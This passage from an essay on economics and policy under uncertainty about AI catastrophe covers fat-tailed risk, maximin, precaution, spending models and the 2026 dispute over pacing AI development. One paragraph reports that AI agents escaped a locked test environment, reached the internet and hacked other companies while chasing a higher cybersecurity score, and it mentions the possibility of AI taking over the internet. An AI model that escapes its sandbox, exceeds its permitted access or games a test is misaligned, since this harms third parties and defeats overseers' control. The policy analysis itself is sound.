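William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, answered in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem holds only in the special case where the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero and the tail is very fat, not just fat.

A society that accepted the first condition would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, which is absurd. This is fanaticism again, applied to losses instead of gains, and capping the loss avoids it.

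A simplified model shows how fat the tail must be for the expected loss to be infinite. Suppose the chance that consumption falls to a fraction $c$ of its present level, or lower, is proportional to $c^a$. If $a$ is 3, each further tenfold fall is 1,000 times less likely. If $\eta$ is 2, each further fall does ten times as much harm, so it adds a hundredth as much to the expected loss, and the total stays finite. If $\eta$ is 5, each does 10,000 times as much harm and adds ten times as much to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. In general, the expected loss is finite only if $\eta$ is less than $1 + a$.

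To estimate $a$, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He estimated $a$ at roughly 4 for falls of more than about 15%, and at about 2.4 for the few falls of more than 70%. Even the lower figure would require $\eta$ to be at least 3.4, well above Weitzman's value of 2.

However, the data come from single countries. A ruined country can import food, receive aid and rebuild, but the whole world could not get help from outside. The record also contains no global collapse, the sort of event that a short record of a fat-tailed hazard tends to leave out.

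Nordhaus also used ice cores to argue that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already argued that such a limit on temperature does not usefully limit the loss, which could be as large as the value of civilisation. He added that his main idea did not depend on the particular mathematics he used.

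Nordhaus is right that the infinite loss comes from assumptions nobody has to accept. But Weitzman's practical worry holds even if the loss is finite, because an analyst who picks 100 instead of 10,000 for the value of survival gets a very different policy. Nordhaus also points out that a huge expected loss from any catastrophe justifies spending only if the spending reduces that loss. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect how much people spend on asteroid defence.

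### Does the theorem apply to AI?

Both economists mentioned AI in passing. Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a list of possible disasters, though climate change worried him more than the others, and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement". The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, links the theorem to extinction by AI. It also cites the economist Charles Jones's estimates of how much to spend on prevention, but those estimates do not rely on the theorem. None of these works derives the theorem for AI.

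The shape of the utility function matters just as much when economists apply ordinary expected utility to AI. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what risk of immediate extinction a society should accept in exchange for much faster growth. If AI raises growth to 30% a year, people discount the future at 3% a year, and $\eta$ is 1.5, the society should accept a risk of no more than about 0.0028%, or 1 in 36,000. It should accept far more when $\eta$ is 1 or 0.7, because utility has a ceiling only when $\eta$ is above 1. The ceiling limits how much utility even unlimited wealth can add.

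The comparison with climate change holds only in part. Climate scientists can define warming precisely and have physical models of it. Weitzman drew on twenty-two published studies to estimate a rough 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C, though Nordhaus objected to how he combined them. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that people cannot yet list the possible harms of the most advanced AI, let alone give them probabilities. Weitzman's derivation needs a measurable quantity with an unknown spread, and AI risk does not have one. But his underlying concern, that people have too little experience of the extremes, applies even more strongly to AI.

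AI also has a much larger upside than global warming. A superintelligent machine might cure cancer, for example, so uncertainty about AI widens the range of good outcomes as well as bad ones.

Carpenter and colleagues propose having one group write detailed stories of AI catastrophes while insurers separately estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism, where a government programme has asked them to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The proposed exercise would lengthen the list of known dangers and might expose some stories as implausible. But the probabilities would still be matters of judgement, and some dangers would remain unimagined.

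### Choosing by the worst case

Some decision rules need no probabilities. The best known is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With option A, you either get $100 or get shot. With option B, you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B seems the sensible choice.

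Maximin and expected value can disagree about superintelligence. In this table the numbers are invented, and zero stands for life as it is now.

| Option | If people can control the machine | If they cannot | Worst case | Expected value with a 5% chance of no control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build it | +100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | +45 |
| Do not build it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Building has the higher expected value as long as the chance of losing control is below about 9%. Maximin rules it out however small that chance is, even if the benefit were a thousand times larger.

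Many economists therefore object that maximin makes sense only for people with an infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein, a legal scholar, replies that the rule is meant for cases in which people have no probabilities to weigh. But he thinks such ignorance is rare. Officials can often give a range, such as 1% to 5%. In the table, that range favours building, while a range of 2% to 30% would leave the matter open.

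Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and avoiding the worst case means giving up little. The choice in the table meets only the first condition. Sunstein says that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in wealth and health. He adds that a society that devoted vast resources to removing every conceivable catastrophe could have none left for dangers that are less extreme but much more likely.

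He still considers it reasonable for governments to take strong protective measures when a catastrophe is a genuine possibility, its probability is unknown and waiting for more information would be unwise, and he names AI as an example. These measures need not include a ban. Gardiner likewise restricts maximin to realistic threats, so anyone who uses it needs a standard for what counts as possible, such as one of those Betz distinguished.

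### Precaution against ruin

Taleb and colleagues defend a stricter rule for a narrower set of cases. Their precautionary principle forbids an action suspected of risking severe harm to the public unless scientists are nearly certain that it is safe, and the action's proponents must supply the evidence. They would apply the principle only to risks of ruin, meaning irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system, such as human extinction. For local or reversible harms, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

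One of their arguments is that small risks of ruin add up. If an action carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin and people repeat it 10,000 times, the chance of ruin is

$$1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

and after 50,000 times it is above 99%. This is a good reason to worry about a series of ever more powerful AI systems, each with a small chance of killing everyone. It has less force if the danger comes from a single step and passes once people have taken it safely. In either case, expected value can take account of the repetition without a special principle.

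Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is permanent, so its harm is infinite and no finite benefit can justify any chance of it. This argument is weaker, because if two options both carry some chance of ruin, both have infinite expected harm and the argument gives no way to choose between them. They answer that some risks are practically zero, since the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. But that means ignoring probabilities below some threshold, which has the same problems as any other threshold.

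The principle has also proved difficult to apply. Taleb and colleagues accept small-scale nuclear power, because the harm from an accident would be local and well studied, but want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread uncontrollably. Weitzman was just as concerned about fat tails, yet he thought a disaster from such crops very unlikely, since natural selection has already tried countless combinations of genes. Sunstein remarks that two once-standard examples for maximin, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly out of date.

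Superintelligence seems to fit the criteria better than crops do. Software can spread around the world in minutes, and nobody could reverse an extinction. But the principle applies to any "suspected" risk, so its supporters would still have to say how much evidence justifies a suspicion.

### When caution costs lives

Refusing to build superintelligence could also kill people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that such a machine might cure. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, not to Russian roulette. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if it goes well. Let $x$ be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Building it raises life expectancy if

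$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any $x$ below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years of life, the limit drops to 33%.

A gamble can improve the average outcome and still be terrible. In Bostrom's model, developing AGI with a 96% risk of catastrophe raises life expectancy from 40 years to 56, but everyone will almost certainly die at once, much like the person who accepts too many of the devil's trades. The model also counts only people who are already alive. When Bostrom lets safety improve with time, the best plan is often to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent".

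Defenders of precaution can reply that humanity could recover from a delay but not from extinction. A ten-year delay would cause at most about 620 million deaths, assuming 170,000 people die each day and superintelligence would have prevented every death from the first day. Those deaths are irreversible too, but the survivors could still build superintelligence later. Extinction would kill all eight billion people. If only people alive today count, the delay therefore saves lives on balance when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 8 percentage points. If future generations count as well, a much smaller reduction is enough.

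This reply is a stronger argument for a delay than for a permanent ban, which would give up the benefits for good. Even a delay could make other disasters more likely. If it exposed everyone to a deadly plague that only superintelligence could stop, the worst case for not building the machine would also be −1,000, and the two options in the table would tie under maximin. To choose between them, people would have to judge which disaster is more likely, even if only roughly.

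## How much priority should AI risk get under this uncertainty?

Governments have limited money and attention, and they also need both for pandemics, wars and poverty. How much they devote to AI risk should depend on more than the probability of superintelligence.

### From a probability to a priority

Four other things matter: the chance of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives, how far extra effort lowers that chance, how much others are already spending, and what the same effort could achieve elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving this century and would then have a 10% chance of killing everyone. A $10 billion safety programme would prevent one in a thousand of those catastrophes. On average it saves

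$$0.3 \times 0.1 \times 0.001 \times 8 \text{ billion} = 240{,}000 \text{ lives}$$

at about $42,000 each. A sceptic who gives superintelligence only a 3% chance gets a price of about $420,000. Either price is a bargain by the standards of American transport officials and poor value by those of the best global health charities. So two people who disagree tenfold about superintelligence may still agree about the programme, provided they agree on what the money would otherwise do.

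The one-in-a-thousand figure is the hardest to defend, because nobody has measured how much safety work reduces the danger from a machine that doesn't exist. If the true figure is one in a million, each life costs $42 million even at the higher probability. The figure also depends on what others have already funded. The first researchers on a neglected problem can take the most promising ideas, so a second $10 billion will probably achieve less than the first. AI companies have commercial reasons to make their systems obey instructions, so public money is more useful for work they would rather avoid, such as letting outsiders look for faults.

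### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to calculate the right amount. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per head. Jones's main calculation counts only people who are already alive.

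In the model, a single risk of extinction arrives after $T$ years. It is $\delta_0$ if people spend nothing on reducing it. If they spend a share $s$ of their income every year until then, it falls to

$$\delta(s) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,(1-\xi)^{Ts}$$

Here $\varphi$ is the share of the risk that spending can remove, and $\xi$ is the fraction of that share that spending a year's national income would remove. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years, and $\varphi$ and $\xi$ are both one half. People choose the $s$ that best balances lost consumption against a better chance of survival.

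In Jones's baseline, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. It falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, to 7.2% if a year's income removes only a fifth of the removable risk, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the whole risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. Since nobody knows the true inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very low or too hard to reduce.

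These shares look too high even on Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person 1.58 years' income, and it reduces the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the life that a typical American will have left in ten years at roughly 122 years' consumption in today's terms. The reduction is therefore worth about 0.4 years' income, a quarter of what it costs. The equation for the best $s$ appears to count the lost consumption once, although people give it up in each of the ten years. Here is the same model with and without that correction:

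| Extinction risk if nothing is spent | Share of income to spend each year, by Jones's equation | Share when all ten years' costs count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | 5.3% | 0 |
| 1% (Jones's baseline) | 15.8% | 0 |
| 3% (median AI expert) | 27.4% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

The 2022 tournament's forecasts of 0.38% and 3% cover the years to 2100, so treating either as the risk for one decade overstates the case for spending.

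With the correction, spending is worthwhile when the risk is above about 2.4%, so a sceptic should spend nothing and a worried expert should spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But this threshold depends on a pessimistic assumption about how much spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline, spending a full year of American output, around $30 trillion, would remove only a quarter of the total risk, and the first $1 billion would lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 9 million. Greaves and MacAskill's guess for $1 billion of carefully targeted spending was 1 in 100,000, almost 90 times as much. If the first $1 billion achieved even a tenth of the reduction they guess, it would be worth spending for the sake of American lives alone.

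Jones is still right that, for some plausible inputs, ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large sums without counting future generations. But a government can't use the model to find out whether those inputs are true. A sceptic and a worried expert trying to settle a disagreement about budgets would learn more from studying what the first few billion dollars can achieve than from arguing about when superintelligence might arrive.

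### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio whose second edition appeared in February 2026, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments deciding when to regulate AI. Rules made early, on thin evidence, may prove useless or harmful, but waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed, because AI can change faster than researchers can study its effects.

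Waiting is valuable only if people learn something in the meantime. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives this as the reason a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that researchers can learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two before the most dangerous abilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

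Amodei wants to delay the technology while research continues, whereas politicians who call for more evidence usually want to delay the rules while development continues. Delaying the rules is much riskier if the worried experts are right. If the sceptics are right, delaying the rules does little harm, while delaying the technology needlessly postpones cures and other benefits.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell examine the demand for evidence before regulation. They point out that tobacco companies spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation. They also argue that the available evidence gives a distorted picture of AI's harms. Companies decide what outsiders may see, as Anthropic later did with METR's study, and researchers can document familiar harms more easily than unprecedented ones. A government that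 refuses to require disclosure until it has evidence of harm may never get that evidence, because it would come from disclosure. They propose starting with rules that generate information, such as registration of powerful models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

The tobacco story has the same weakness as the Rutherford story, though, because people forget the scares that more research put to rest. Industries with something to hide will ask for more evidence, but so will people with honest doubts. The better argument for Casper and colleagues' proposal is that both groups ought to accept it. People who sincerely want more evidence have little reason to oppose rules for collecting it, unless those rules are expensive or expose trade secrets.

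### What a study is worth

Economists measure the value of information by how much it improves the average outcome of a decision. In the earlier example, a $200 billion programme would cut the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth, so it is worth the money only if the risk is above 2%. If officials think the true risk is equally likely to be 3% or 0.38%, the average is 1.69% and the expected benefit is $169 billion. That is less than the cost, so they should turn the programme down.

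A research project that revealed which figure was true would be worth up to $50 billion, even though it would prevent no catastrophes itself. Half the time it would find the higher risk, and the officials would spend $200 billion on the programme for a benefit of $300 billion, a net gain of $100 billion. The other half of the time they would turn the programme down, as they would have done without the research.

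Real research is less reliable. If its verdict is right 80% of the time, a verdict of high risk leaves the officials with an average estimate of

$$0.8 \times 3\% + 0.2 \times 0.38\% \approx 2.48\%$$

At that risk the programme gains about $48 billion, and the researchers reach that verdict half the time, so the research is worth about $24 billion. But if the research is right only 60% of the time, a verdict of high risk raises the estimate to only 1.95%. The officials would then reject the programme whatever the researchers found, so the research is worth nothing for this decision.

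The calculation also has to include the effect of delay. Suppose the 80% reliable study takes two years, and a programme that starts two years late prevents fewer catastrophes. If it would prevent less than about 8% of them instead of 10%, it would no longer be worth $200 billion even if the study found that the risk was high, so the study's result could not justify the programme. The officials can avoid some of this loss by starting the cheapest parts of the programme at once and stopping them if the study finds that the risk is low.

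The $10 billion version of the programme is worthwhile at either figure, so there would be no reason to delay it for a study of which figure is right.

Studies of whether AI systems get harder to control as they become more capable would be especially useful to these officials, because sceptics and worried experts expect different results. Another survey of researchers' probability of doom would probably change the estimate far less.

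### AI as normal technology

Money and attention that go to superintelligence cannot go to reducing the harms that AI already causes. Müller describes several of these harms. Companies collect enormous amounts of data about people and use it to manipulate what they buy and how they vote. Systems that help decide who gets credit or bail may be biased, and the people affected often cannot find out how a decision was made. In 2020, Müller complained that the press often talked as if only future technology would raise ethical issues.

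In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction crowds out these concerns. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about the public, but it doesn't settle what happens in a parliament, where bills compete for limited time.

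Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable for policy, make a more thorough case for different priorities in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. After a method is invented, companies have to build products around it, and people and institutions have to change how they work, which is slow wherever mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to give society time to adapt and to keep people in control. Rendall and colleagues, who are much more worried about superintelligence, report that sceptics raise a similar doubt, that even brilliant ideas must still get through procurement and production.

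Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its source. Better defences against cyberattacks, for example, help against criminals as well as rogue AI. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few approved companies. If AI is a normal technology, such restrictions reduce competition, concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few possible points of failure. They don't think governments can simply compromise between the two views, because a measure that helps if superintelligence is coming could do real damage if it is not.

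The argument from slow adoption is strong for hospitals, courts and most businesses, but weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research almost as soon as they have trained it. Resilience works best against disasters that people can recover from. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that an AI system could cause an unrecoverable disaster only if people had given it a lot of power, which sensible institutions would not do without first testing it in less important roles.

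An incident in July 2026 complicates that answer. OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody had deliberately given them that access. They were trying to score higher on a test of cybersecurity skills. But the agents did little economic damage, and the companies they attacked are still running, so defenders of resilience can also cite the incident as support. Amodei worries that a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could do catastrophic damage, and he thinks such a group might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

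### What both sides can accept

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself, which brings them close to Casper and colleagues. Incident reports would show how often systems misbehave, and whistleblower protection would help regulators learn about faults that companies hide. Independent tests can check for bias as well as dangerous abilities. These measures would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived, and none requires the two sides to agree on a probability.

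They are also popular. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. It also quotes the governance expert Nuala O'Connor, who sees bipartisan support for safety requirements, possibly including independent testing and incident reporting. Even at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, Londono (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* for light-touch rules that address the core concerns without sacrificing innovation.

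The shared measures leave out those that would matter most if the worried experts are right. Incident reports, for example, are of little use if the first serious incident leaves no chance to learn from it. Anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% will see the shared measures as a start and will also want some way to slow AI down.

### The dispute over pacing

In an open letter on 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including senior executives, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The Decoder points out that they did not ask for a pause and that they disagree with one another about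 much else. In the letter, which is reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they say that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

The letter is in effect a request for tools to slow AI if that becomes necessary. A driver who doesn't expect to brake hard still wants working brakes, and research that reveals a danger is much less useful if nobody can act on it. People can therefore support the letter without thinking superintelligence is likely, as long as they think that AI might at some point advance faster than anyone can check it and that the tools' drawbacks are acceptable. One drawback is that inspecting computers and laboratories around the world would give governments new powers, which some would abuse.

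At the end of November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced development. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, and the government could block training runs or releases. In the meantime, Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

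Some of these five elements depend more than others on the probability of superintelligence. The threat of cyberattacks and biological weapons, neither of which requires superintelligence, justifies risk assessments, audits and evaluators. The speed limit makes sense only if one takes rapid self-improvement seriously, though such improvement could be dangerous even if it stopped well short of superintelligence.

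Amodei still considers a halt both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This reason also depends on what AI becomes. If it is a normal technology, coming second would be a commercial setback, and a country could safely wait. If superintelligence is near, coming second could matter enormously, but the danger of rushing to build it could also be enormous.

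Other critics think Amodei's plan is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had earlier described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50, but changed this to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait, and he wants the car to stop. He optimistically assumes that reaching the most dangerous level would take six more generations of models after self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days after each one would then add at most 84 days. The proposed legal wait would add 360 to 540 days, which is much closer to the extra year or two that Amodei says would make a great difference. Either delay would be shorter in practice, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

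In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the premise that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small, which he says Amodei asserts without argument. The objection is fair, but the critics have not shown that careful engineering will fail, either. Someone unsure who is right can still consider how much a delay would sacrifice. Waiting 60 to 90 days per model is a small sacrifice compared with a ban, so a much lower probability of disaster is enough to justify it.

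A worldwide halt requires the most confidence that the risk is high. Scher and colleagues would prohibit, possibly for decades, training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, a limit that several current models already exceed. They concede that this would forgo benefits, give up America's lead and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They also say that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Their main argument is that societies already take strict precautions, in nuclear power for example, against far smaller dangers than a 10% chance of extinction. That is a good argument for someone who accepts the 10%, but for someone who puts the risk at 0.01%, the same precautions would mean giving up decades of medical and scientific progress for very little added safety.

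Sceptics of superintelligence still have a reason to care about the race between countries. Rendall and colleagues argue that fear of a rival's superintelligence could lead to war, because a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may be quick to strike in a crisis. This could happen even if superintelligence were impossible. Agreements that let each side see what the other is doing would reduce this danger whatever AI turns out to be capable of.

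The investor David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, attacks Amodei's proposals from the opposite side. He calls them regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Fortune (2026) reports his charge that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win favourable rules. The worry is reasonable. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that the biggest companies already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder.

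Neither the charge nor the reply to it depends on how likely superintelligence is. A company can profit from a rule that also prevents a disaster, as makers of seat belts did, and a rule can be useless even if its supporters are sincere. The charge is a reason to look closely at who would bear the costs, and Sacks is specific about this. In October he objected to a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would treat any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations as a frontier system. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that a fixed threshold would eventually cover much smaller ones. Congress could meet that objection by raising the threshold as computing gets cheaper, but a model that was dangerous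 at $10^{25}$ operations would be just as dangerous once it became cheap to train, and the higher threshold could exempt it.
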